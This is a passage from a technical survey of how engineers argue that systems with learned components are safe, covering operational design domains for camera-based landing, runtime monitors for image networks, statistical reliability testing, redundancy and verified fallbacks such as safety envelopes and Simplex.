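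Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can enumerate or precisely describe the set of all off-topic answers, so they check the limit on a finite sample of forbidden answers. The certificate therefore covers every wording of the prompt but only the forbidden answers in that sample.

The method also cannot assess answers whose meaning depends on the question. "Yes" is a good answer to many health questions but a lie in reply to "Are you human?", and the small model gives it the same probability in both cases. If that probability is 0.02, and the answer counts as two tokens including the end marker, the bound with k = 2 is 0.32, which gives no protection. Bad advice on the right topic also passes, such as a health chatbot's recommendation to take painkillers with wine.

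### Restricting what people may say

A filter on free text has to classify messages by meaning without a specification of that meaning, so it will block some harmless messages and let some harmful ones through. The alternative is to restrict the language, as air traffic control has done for decades with standard phrases set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. A routine instruction consists of an aircraft's call sign followed by a verb and a value, such as "descend to flight level eight zero". Speakers say "niner" for nine so that listeners don't mistake it for "five", and pilots read important instructions back so that the controller can correct mistakes.

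Ambiguous wording contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history. At Tenerife in 1977, a crew began its take-off without permission and reported that it was "now at take-off". The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was waiting and replied "OK". The aircraft hit another airliner on the runway, and 583 people died. Under current rules, a controller says "take-off" only to clear an aircraft for take-off or to cancel that clearance. Controllers and pilots say "departure" in other contexts.

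A very narrow language can have a complete specification. Suppose an instruction consists of one of 20 call signs, "climb" or "descend", and one of 41 flight levels. There are only 1,640 possible instructions, so engineers can write down the correct interpretation of each and test them all. A short conventional program can interpret these instructions, so this step doesn't need a learned component.

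However, the program needs a transcript, which a learned speech recogniser usually has to produce from radio audio. Sound is as hard to specify as images. If the recogniser turns garbled audio into a garbled transcript, the program can reject it. But if it transcribes "two five zero" as "two nine zero", the result is still a legal instruction, and the program will interpret it exactly as its specification requires. The readback can catch such an error, but only if someone compares it with what the controller meant to say.

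Speakers also depart from the standard phrases, sometimes because none of them fits. The official rules then call for clear, concise plain language. A pilot with smoke in the cabin may have to describe something no standard phrase covers, so messages outside the restricted language are especially likely in an emergency. A system that accepts only standard phrases needs a person to take over when this happens.

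A safety case would therefore need measurements, from recordings of the airspace, of how often speakers depart from the phrases and how often the recogniser turns one legal instruction into another. If the rates were 2% and 1%, the program would reject about 20 of every 1,000 messages and pass them to a person. It would also accept about ten wrong instructions without detecting the error, so these mistakes are more dangerous even though they are less frequent.

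Developers can similarly restrict a language model's output. In Koomullil's system, the model proposes each action in a fixed format, and a small verified program checks written conditions before allowing it. In tests on a set of files, the program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions Koomullil had inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. The other 33% got through because the conditions did not rule them out.

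## Limiting the inputs: declared conditions and runtime monitors

Air traffic control makes spoken instructions easier to specify by limiting what people may say. Nobody can limit what appears in front of a camera in the same way, but developers can declare the conditions in which a component should work and add runtime monitors that reject unsuitable inputs. Proofs about images would be much more useful if these measures narrowed "every possible image" to a set that someone could describe.

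### Conditions for landing by camera

The written list of conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from a standard for automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later adapted it to learned components in aircraft. An ODD is usually narrower than the full range of conditions a system may meet, which nobody can specify. Designers must therefore ensure that the system operates only inside its ODD.

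Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, wrote an ODD for a system that works out an aircraft's position during landing from where the runway appears in a camera image. Most of it consists of ranges for six numbers. They describe a cone of airspace in front of the runway and how the aircraft may be tilted within it. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, revised the ranges:

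| Quantity | 2024 range | 2026 range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the runway | 150 to 5,560 m | 280 to 6,000 m |
| Downward angle of the path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle from the centre line | ±4° | ±3° |
| Yaw (heading relative to the runway) | ±10° | ±24°, then ±18.5° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Roll (bank) | ±10° | ±30°, then ±15°, then ±10° |

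The two versions measure from slightly different points on the runway, so their figures are not exactly comparable. The 2024 version also requires that the runway have a "piano" (the standard pattern of stripes near its start), that nothing hide it, and that the aircraft be in the approach cone of only one runway. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, add a requirement for clear daylight without fog or rain.

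Bougacha and colleagues revised the ranges because the original cone produced unrealistic landings. A single set of ranges for the whole approach permits the same 10-degree bank at three nautical miles as at 150 metres, where the aircraft is about eight metres above the ground. The new version divides the approach into three segments and narrows the permitted bank as the aircraft gets closer. It also adds airports with several runways, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic but were missing from the first version of LARD, a public collection of landing images. A narrow ODD is easier to describe and test, but it can exclude most of the system's intended uses.

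The relations between parameters can be harder to write down than their ranges. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider some of them almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on the weather. They therefore derive the ODD from recorded conditions x₁ to x_N. Each recorded point gives any new condition x a score α_i(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 further away. The combined score is

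α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)),

and x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. For example, two recorded points that give scores of 0.5 and 0.4 produce a combined score of 0.7. If engineers mark some conditions as unacceptable, the program shrinks the influence of nearby points until those conditions fall below the threshold. This method captures relations that nobody has written down, but only if the recordings contain them. It also needs measured quantities such as speed and altitude, so it does not describe the images either.

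### Why the cone does not define the images

The cone specifies where the camera may be but not what its images will show. Cappi and colleagues first translate their ODD into an "infinite set" of images, containing every picture a camera might take while landing on any of a huge number of runways, and they call this version unusable. Strictly speaking, the set is finite, but nobody can list its members or write a formula that picks them out.

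Two aircraft in exactly the same position can receive very different images. One may see wet concrete and long shadows, the other worn paint and a newly built hangar. If s is the aircraft's position and attitude and z is everything else that affects the picture, the images in the ODD are

{camera(s, z) : s in the cone, z permitted}.

The six ranges limit s, and words such as "daylight" limit a small part of z. To turn this expression into a set of pixel values, engineers would need a complete description of z and an exact model of the camera, which image generators also lack.

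Cappi and colleagues narrow the set by translating some conditions into properties of the image. They can use the geometry of the approach and the camera's focal length to calculate where in the image the runway may appear. They can also translate weather limits into ranges of brightness and contrast, and then check a dataset against them. Like the height limit for pedestrians, these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a photograph of a motorway can also have the right brightness and a grey strip in the right place.

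Dario and colleagues checked LARD's 12,212 training images against the 2024 cone and found that only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside it. They used each image's recorded position and attitude, not its pixels. They could not check weather or lighting because the dataset did not record either. Training data may therefore not match even the part of an ODD that engineers can state in numbers.

### Covering every combination of conditions

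EASA's guidance asks for test data that cover the whole ODD, but it does not say how to demonstrate this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose dividing each variable into bins and requiring at least one test in every relevant combination. They applied this to VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system whose inputs are a few physical quantities. They used 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest and 9 for the previous advisory:

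100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

They then fixed the intruder's vertical speed and ignored the previous advisory, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000. Two physical constraints removed 60.2% of these, leaving 76,416.

One constraint excludes encounters in which the aircraft cannot get close enough in time. The ownship can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a near collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest relative altitude that matters is therefore

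h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

At 10 seconds this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds it covers the full range of 1,500 feet. The other constraint excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The formula implies that the altitude limit removes only about a fifth of the combinations, so most of the reduction comes from excluding aircraft that are moving apart. That exclusion is harder to justify because a faulty advisory to climb could create a conflict when the ownship is descending away from an intruder above it, and the tests would not cover that case. The much larger cut from 55 million to 192,000 did not come from physical constraints. The previous advisory affects what VerticalCAS recommends, so testing each combination only once leaves eight of the previous advisory's nine values untried.

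Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million recorded states from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Those simulations were not designed for coverage. Engineers can use the list of empty combinations to choose specific cases to run next. Full coverage would still show only that someone had tested each region once, and the team describes it as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

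Images have too many possible combinations of pixel values to enumerate. Even dividing each pixel of a 28 × 28 image into just two bins, dark and light, gives 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10²³⁶. For VerticalCAS, a short equation of motion rules out impossible states, but there is no comparable equation for photographs.

Engineers can bin the conditions instead of the pixels. Ten bins for each of the six landing parameters give a million combinations per runway, and ten levels each of light, haze and surface wetness raise this to a billion. By comparison, Bougacha and colleagues planned 30 images per runway from each of their five image sources. Binning also gives a weaker guarantee for images than for VerticalCAS states, because two states in the same bin differ by a few feet or seconds, while two images in the same bin may show different airports.

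### Three kinds of monitor

An operational design domain (ODD) limits the inputs only if something enforces it during operation, and even then a component can fail inside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates these failures with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. The detector may fail on a Chinese sign, which is outside its ODD, or on a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD but may have too few examples in the training data. It may also fail on a sign that the training data covered but the network did not learn.

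Dario and colleagues assign a separate monitor to each of these problems:

| Monitor | What it checks | Version in the runway experiment |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | whether the declared conditions hold | compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the 2024 cone |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor | whether the input resembles the training data | measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges |
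| Model-scope monitor | whether the network shows signs of failing | examines values from the network's last layer |

Their OOD monitor fits a curve to each of the four image properties across the training set and rejects an image if any property has an extreme value. Their model-scope monitor records the last-layer values for correct detections during training, groups them and draws a box around each group. It rejects detections whose values fall outside the boxes.

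Other researchers often use "OOD detection" for both of the last two kinds. Dario and colleagues separate them because an odd value inside the network may come from an unfamiliar image or from the network misreading a familiar one.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three monitors on the task of finding a runway in an image. They trained a small version of YOLOv5, a common object detector, on 6,410 images from inside the cone, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place, meaning that the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles was less than 70% of the area they covered together.

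The network made errors on 20.2% of the images. Residual hazard is the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitors accept its answer. Availability cost is the share on which the network is right but the monitors reject the image. The last column follows from the published figures:

| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
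| None | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and model scope | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD and model scope | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors lowers residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, but they wrongly reject 31.1% of the images. Much of the reduction comes from rejecting so many images, since rejecting the same share (40.8%) at random would lower residual hazard to about 0.120. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accept. The ODD and OOD monitors on their own did only slightly better than random rejection.

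Some of this loss of availability is intentional. The ODD monitor rejects every image from outside the cone, even if the network's answer is right, because nobody has declared the network fit for use there. About a fifth of the test images were from outside the cone, probably more than in normal airline flying. The monitors were also simple, chosen to illustrate the categories. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

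In a second experiment, they corrupted the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor cannot detect such changes, since the aircraft's position stays the same. These are some of the results for the other two:

| Corruption | Residual hazard, no monitor | Residual hazard, OOD monitor | Availability cost, OOD monitor | Residual hazard, model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
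| Mild fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 |
| Severe fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 |
| Severe brightness | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.401 |
| Mild noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 |
| Severe noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 |

The OOD monitor reached zero residual hazard by rejecting all or nearly all of the images. That is sensible under severe noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of them, but under mild noise the network was still right on 68%. Dario and colleagues consider such high rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice.

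Frosted blur was more dangerous. At medium severity, it nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, compared with 19.1% without corruption. The four image properties it measures had barely changed. The model-scope monitor caught about 20% of the network's errors on clean images but only 6% under severe noise, probably because the noise also disturbed the values it relies on.

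### What the theory excludes

A better OOD monitor might avoid some of these failures, but any monitor is limited in what it can learn from training data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider an algorithm trained only on examples from the familiar distribution in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In use, the algorithm must classify familiar inputs and reject those from another distribution it has never seen. They call the task learnable if, for every pair of distributions in a given family, the algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available detector when given enough examples.

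Let R_in(h) be detector h's error rate on familiar inputs, R_out(h) its error rate on unfamiliar ones, and α the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires

min_h [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) min_h R_in(h) + α min_h R_out(h)

for every α from 0 up to but not including 1. The right side allows a different detector for each job, while the left side requires one detector to do both. Suppose that images of thin fog occur in both distributions. A detector that accepts everything can be perfect on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything is perfect on unfamiliar ones, so the right side is zero. A single detector has to either accept or reject thin fog and will be wrong some of the time, so the left side is greater than zero. The equation fails, and no algorithm can learn the task in general.

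The task can remain impossible even if no input belongs to both distributions. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited complexity that can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many inputs. Training examples may not determine whether an input that falls between them is familiar. If the training images have brightness values of 0.31 and 0.33, an image at 0.32 could be either familiar or unfamiliar. For fully connected networks, separate distributions make the task learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but with 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible small greyscale images, the number of examples needed could be far too large to collect.

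Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition so that the number of examples needed may depend on the particular distributions, with no limit known in advance. Separate distributions are still not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, but additional assumptions make the task learnable:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable without a fixed limit on examples? | Learnable with a fixed limit? |
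|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A gap of more than τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | yes | yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Familiar or unfamiliar inputs have a sufficiently smooth probability density | yes | yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region, with no holes or dents | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
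| A convex region, and familiar inputs have a probability density | yes | no |

When there is a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a monitor can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject everything else. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate.

To use it on images, engineers would have to know τ and choose a suitable measure of distance. Pixel distance works badly, because a slight turn of the camera changes many pixels while a small object on the runway changes only a few. Tramèr and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to define a "small" change to an image.

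The theorems do not show that a particular monitor will fail at a particular airport. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties. But training data alone cannot establish those properties, so a safety argument has to justify them separately.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. Most of them rely on a classifier trained only to separate familiar classes. A network trained to tell cars from trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so if a dog shares features with trucks, the network may confidently classify it as a truck.

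Some methods measure how far a network's internal features for an image lie from its features for the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance score ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random image from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another family of monitors treats a classifier's uncertainty about the label as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. However, a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar photograph because it shows several objects, and it can label an unfamiliar image with confidence. Across 14 image classifiers, methods set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

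Several obvious remedies also had limited success. Larger models learned more useful features, but even the largest tested could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for outliers similar to those in training.

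Modelling the familiar images directly does not solve the problem either. Suppose that familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs. But if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, 2 is about seven times more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar, while −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar. A monitor based only on the familiar distribution would treat the two values alike.

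This criticism applies most strongly to monitors meant to detect new classes of object, and less to simple checks for a faulty camera. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) find in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional image processing is good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting new classes.

### Predicting danger instead

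Even a perfect test for unfamiliar situations would not show whether a system was in danger. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, show this with a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. When they changed gravity or the pole's length or mass, the system often moved very differently than in training, but in many cases the pole stayed up.

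They therefore built a monitor that predicts violations of a safety requirement. For a car that must stay at least c metres from obstacles, the safety margin is

ρ = (smallest distance to any obstacle over the next five steps) − c.

A trained predictor estimates ρ from the car's recent movements, and the monitor raises an alarm if the estimate falls below an error allowance C. The monitor adjusts C by comparing earlier predictions with what happened. In the long run, C is large enough to cover the prediction error 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of inputs. Developers can also retrain the predictor on cases where it makes large errors.

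Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated small car that steers by 21 laser readings and on a simulated race car. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct:

| Test | Recall, predictor alone | Recall, full method | Precision, predictor alone | Precision, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, five laser readings missing | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
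| Small car, noisy laser readings | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Race car, up to five other cars | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The alarms came on average 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead, out of a possible five, but with five other cars on the track, about four in ten were false. With five laser readings missing, adjusting the allowance raised recall only from 0.48 to 0.56. The rest of the improvement came from retraining the predictor on runs with the same fault, so that gain does not show how the monitor would perform under a fault absent from the retraining data.

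The 90% figure is also an average over time. For a run of 200 steps, the theorem guarantees only that the allowance is large enough at least 79.5% of the time. The failures may cluster where they do the most harm. In the experiments, the rate of safe behaviour dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

This approach suits safety better than a test of unfamiliarity does because its requirement concerns distances and collisions. But Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the map, the car's state and every obstacle's position without error. If a camera supplied the obstacles and missed a pedestrian, the monitor would calculate a comfortable safety margin based only on the other obstacles.

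### Does a monitor need the missing specification?

These difficulties suggest a general objection to monitors. A monitor must detect the images that its component will get wrong. To define those images, engineers need the right answer for each one, which is the specification they lacked. A second monitor to check the first would have the same problem.

A perfect monitor for a pedestrian detector is as hard to specify as a pedestrian. Suppose the detector answers yes or no, and a monitor rejects exactly those images on which it is wrong. Engineers could keep the detector's answer whenever the monitor accepts and reverse it whenever the monitor rejects, and the result would be right on every image. Christensen and colleagues make a practical version of this argument when they exclude neural OOD detectors from their method, because each would need its own training, its own safety assurance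 and "another ODD".

A monitor does not have to be perfect, which weakens the argument. It can reject images that the component would have got right and still keep the system safe, so engineers need only a sufficient condition for a correct answer. A monitor that rejects everything trivially meets this requirement because it never accepts a mistake, so a monitor's usefulness depends on how many good images it has to reject. In the runway experiment, the OOD monitor eliminated residual hazard only where it rejected almost everything.

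The argument fails completely for conditions that independent sensors can check. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a robot that measures its distance from an obstacle with a laser and compares it with its braking distance. Satellite navigation and motion sensors can show whether an aircraft is inside the landing cone. The rule for the cone consists of six ranges, so engineers can specify it completely and prove that the code implements it, without defining a runway in pixels.

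Such a monitor also does not always need to be as accurate as the component it protects. At three nautical miles, the 2024 cone extends about 390 metres to either side of the centre line, so a rough position is enough. At the inner end it extends only about 10 metres, so the position must be much more accurate. If the independent sensors were accurate enough to guide the whole landing, the aircraft might not need the camera.

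An independent check establishes that the declared conditions hold, but the component can still give wrong answers under them. In the runway experiment, the operational design domain (ODD) monitor had exact positions, but the network was wrong on 19.6% of the images the monitor accepted. A safety case would need other evidence of the network's reliability under those conditions, or a fallback controller that keeps the aircraft safe when the network fails.

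Other conditions in the landing ODD depend on what the camera can see. An airport database can record that a runway has the standard stripes, although Bougacha and colleagues found that the runway corners in one open database were usually off by a few metres, and sometimes by more after repainting. Instruments beside the runway can measure visibility in fog. But neither would show that a lorry was blocking the view or that snow had covered the stripes. To detect this from the image, a monitor would need its own definition of "visible stripes" in pixels.

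## Statistical testing and verified fallbacks

Developers who cannot fully specify a learned component have two main ways to argue that a system is safe. They can measure how often the component fails and show that the rate is low enough, or they can add a conventional component that keeps the system safe when the learned one is wrong.

### Three billion hours without a failure

The strictest target in civil aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

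By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the one-in-a-billion target takes about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to accumulate them. If developers retrained the network during that time, they would have a new component with a new failure rate, and the earlier hours would no longer count directly.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether fixing bugs during testing could shorten the test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

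Littlewood and Strigini also show how little a clean test says to someone with no prior opinion of a system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a billion hours without failure has only even odds of running a billion more without one. An engineer who starts with strong grounds for confidence can test for less time, but then most of the final confidence comes from those grounds. A proof might provide them for conventional code, but a perception component lacks much of the specification that a proof needs.

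According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Simulation can provide the test hours, as it did for ACAS Xa, but the result then depends on the simulator.

### Less critical functions

The numbers become manageable when a failure would do less harm. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give illustrative targets for an autonomous aircraft. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses a looser one for a system that warns pilots about restricted areas of an airport. The last column follows from the rule of three:

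| Failure | Severity | Target | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty restricted-area warning | minor | 10⁻³ per flight hour | 3,000 hours |
| Runway not detected | major | 10⁻⁴ per approach | 30,000 approaches |
| Wrong latitude | hazardous | 10⁻⁷ per approach | 30 million approaches |
| Wrong pitch angle | catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ per approach | 3 billion approaches |

A lower severity is justified only if something else prevents the accident. In Pai's example, a faulty warning counts as minor because the pilots themselves still look for the signs. Without the pilots, the same network would need a much stricter target.

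### A statistical case for landing by camera

Durand and colleagues treat their runway detector as a black box and propose to certify it by its measured performance, much as engineers qualify hardware. They argue that network designs change too quickly for authorities to certify each one by examining its internal workings, and that allowing only interpretable models would reduce performance.

Developers first list the operating conditions and how often each occurs. The failure probability is then

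P_fail = Σ_c P(c) · fail(c),

where P(c) is the share of operation under condition c and fail(c) is the failure probability under that condition. Both factors matter. Suppose that a detector fails on one foggy approach in 1,000 and never in clear weather. If 2% of approaches are foggy, P_fail is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the target of 10⁻⁴. If the real share is 15%, P_fail is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the same detector misses the target.

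Durand and colleagues varied two conditions in their example, the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. An algorithm chose informative points to test, fitted a simple model of where the detector fails, and used that model to estimate P_fail. They stopped the algorithm after 33 rounds, when the estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the target, to illustrate what an applicant could do after missing the target. The applicant could use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, or improve the network. If the network is to be improved, the testers should describe the general kind of failure to the developers but withhold the failed images, so that the developers cannot train on them.

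For the same reason, a separate team keeps a certification set of 3,488 real images from nine flights, which the developers never see. If the images were independent and the detector made no mistakes, the test would rule out error rates above about 0.09% per image. But images from one flight share the same weather and camera, and often the same runway. If each flight counts as a single trial, nine flights without a mistake rule out only failure rates above 28% per flight. The argument for 10⁻⁴ therefore has to rest mostly on simulation, which Durand and colleagues want applicants to check against flight tests.

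They reduce the mismatch between testing and operation by training on every runway where the aircraft should land, including those at 65 airports that their cargo airline uses. They call this "healthy" overfitting, and it is sensible for an operator with fixed routes. Another gap in the example is that each simulated test covers one point on an approach, whereas the target is for a whole approach, during which the detector receives many images. To compare the test results with the target, engineers need to know how many images the detector must get wrong to cause a failure.

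### From image errors to a hazard rate

Pai works this out for the airport warning system, in which a network looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. An earlier safety analysis set a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight from missed signs. An average flight involves two signs, so the probability of missing each one must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses it in each image with probability m, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

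Σ_{i=7}^{12} C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. For m = 0.1 this is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well within the target, and the limit is reached at m = 0.124. A network that misses one image in ten could therefore be good enough. Using Hoeffding's inequality, Pai calculates that testers need 26,393 independent images to measure the miss rate to within about half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124.

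Successive images of one sign are not independent, though. Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, and it misses the others in about 9% of images. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the system fails to report 1% of signs, fifty times the permitted share.

Pai acknowledges the problem and argues that engineers may assume independence when they set the requirements but not when they verify them. The faded signs show why verification can't rely on that assumption, since a network can meet the requirement for single images while the system misses its target. Testers can avoid the assumption by treating each encounter with a sign as one trial. By the rule of three, they then need about 15,000 encounters without a failure, at signs and in conditions chosen to represent real operation. This would be expensive but possible, though it would not cover false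 alarms, which Pai plans to address later.

### Redundancy and common failures

Engineers have long used redundancy to build reliable hardware from less reliable parts, and Butler and Finelli examine whether it can do the same for software. Suppose that three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails with probability p per execution, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

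3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

With p = 10⁻⁶ and one execution per second, a single version fails about 0.0036 times an hour, while the voting system fails about 10⁻⁸ times. Testers could support the figure for each version with three million failure-free executions, which take 35 days. Supporting the voting system's figure by testing it directly would take about 30,000 years.

That saving depends on the versions failing independently. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the voting system's probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Testing cannot establish independence either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

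Experiments with less reliable programs have found such failures. In one by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can fail together even if their programmers share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose two image networks are each wrong on 10% of difficult images and 0.01% of easy ones, and 1% of images are difficult. Each is wrong on about 0.11% of all images, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one image in 830,000. The actual rate is one in 10,000, because nearly all joint errors occur on difficult images.

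Redundancy still helps in this example, since the joint error rate is a tenth of either network's individual rate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also find clear evidence of some gain from separately developed versions. Salay and Czarnecki suggest varying both the type of model and the training data, which should help more than training different models on the same images.

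The same arithmetic applies to a fallback. If a learned component creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours and the fallback fails in one such situation in 1,000, the accident rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. But the fallback's failure rate must hold in the situations that the learned component creates in operation. Waiting for 3,000 of them would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the combined system. Testers could stage dangerous situations instead, but they might leave out a condition that both creates the danger and disables the fallback. If 1% of the real situations occur in fog that also disables the fallback, the accident rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times higher.

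If engineers can fully specify a fallback, they can prove that it works in every situation its assumptions allow, however rarely those situations occur.

### The safety envelope

In the safety envelope pattern, engineers strengthen the safety requirement until they can specify it completely, then implement it in a programmed component that runs alongside the learned one. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of requiring a car to detect any object instead of only pedestrians. The programmed detector finds obstacles and is solely responsible for avoiding them. The learned detector identifies pedestrians and can improve the car's driving, but only within the limits the programmed component sets.

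For a car travelling at speed v that takes t seconds to react and can brake at a rate a, the limit might be to brake whenever the distance to an obstacle is at most

vt + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 22 metres to stop. Engineers can prove that the car stops in time for any stationary obstacle that the laser scanner reports while it is still beyond that distance, and the proof does not depend on the network's output.

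Salay and Czarnecki describe the aim as a zero error rate, but this rate applies only to the requirement as specified. If a child runs out ten metres ahead, the car brakes immediately but still hits the child at nearly 12 metres per second. A network that recognised the child on the pavement could have slowed the car earlier.

### The Simplex pattern

The Simplex pattern, which engineers first proposed for control systems, normally leaves the learned component in charge and switches to a verified fallback when necessary. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The switch follows one rule:

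allow the learned component's action only if every state it could lead to is in R.

If the system starts in R, either the learned component keeps it there or the fallback takes over while it can still succeed. The safety proof requires the equations of motion, the fallback and the switch, but it does not require a specification of the learned component. It also requires accurate knowledge of the current state, because the switch uses it to check whether the system will remain in R.

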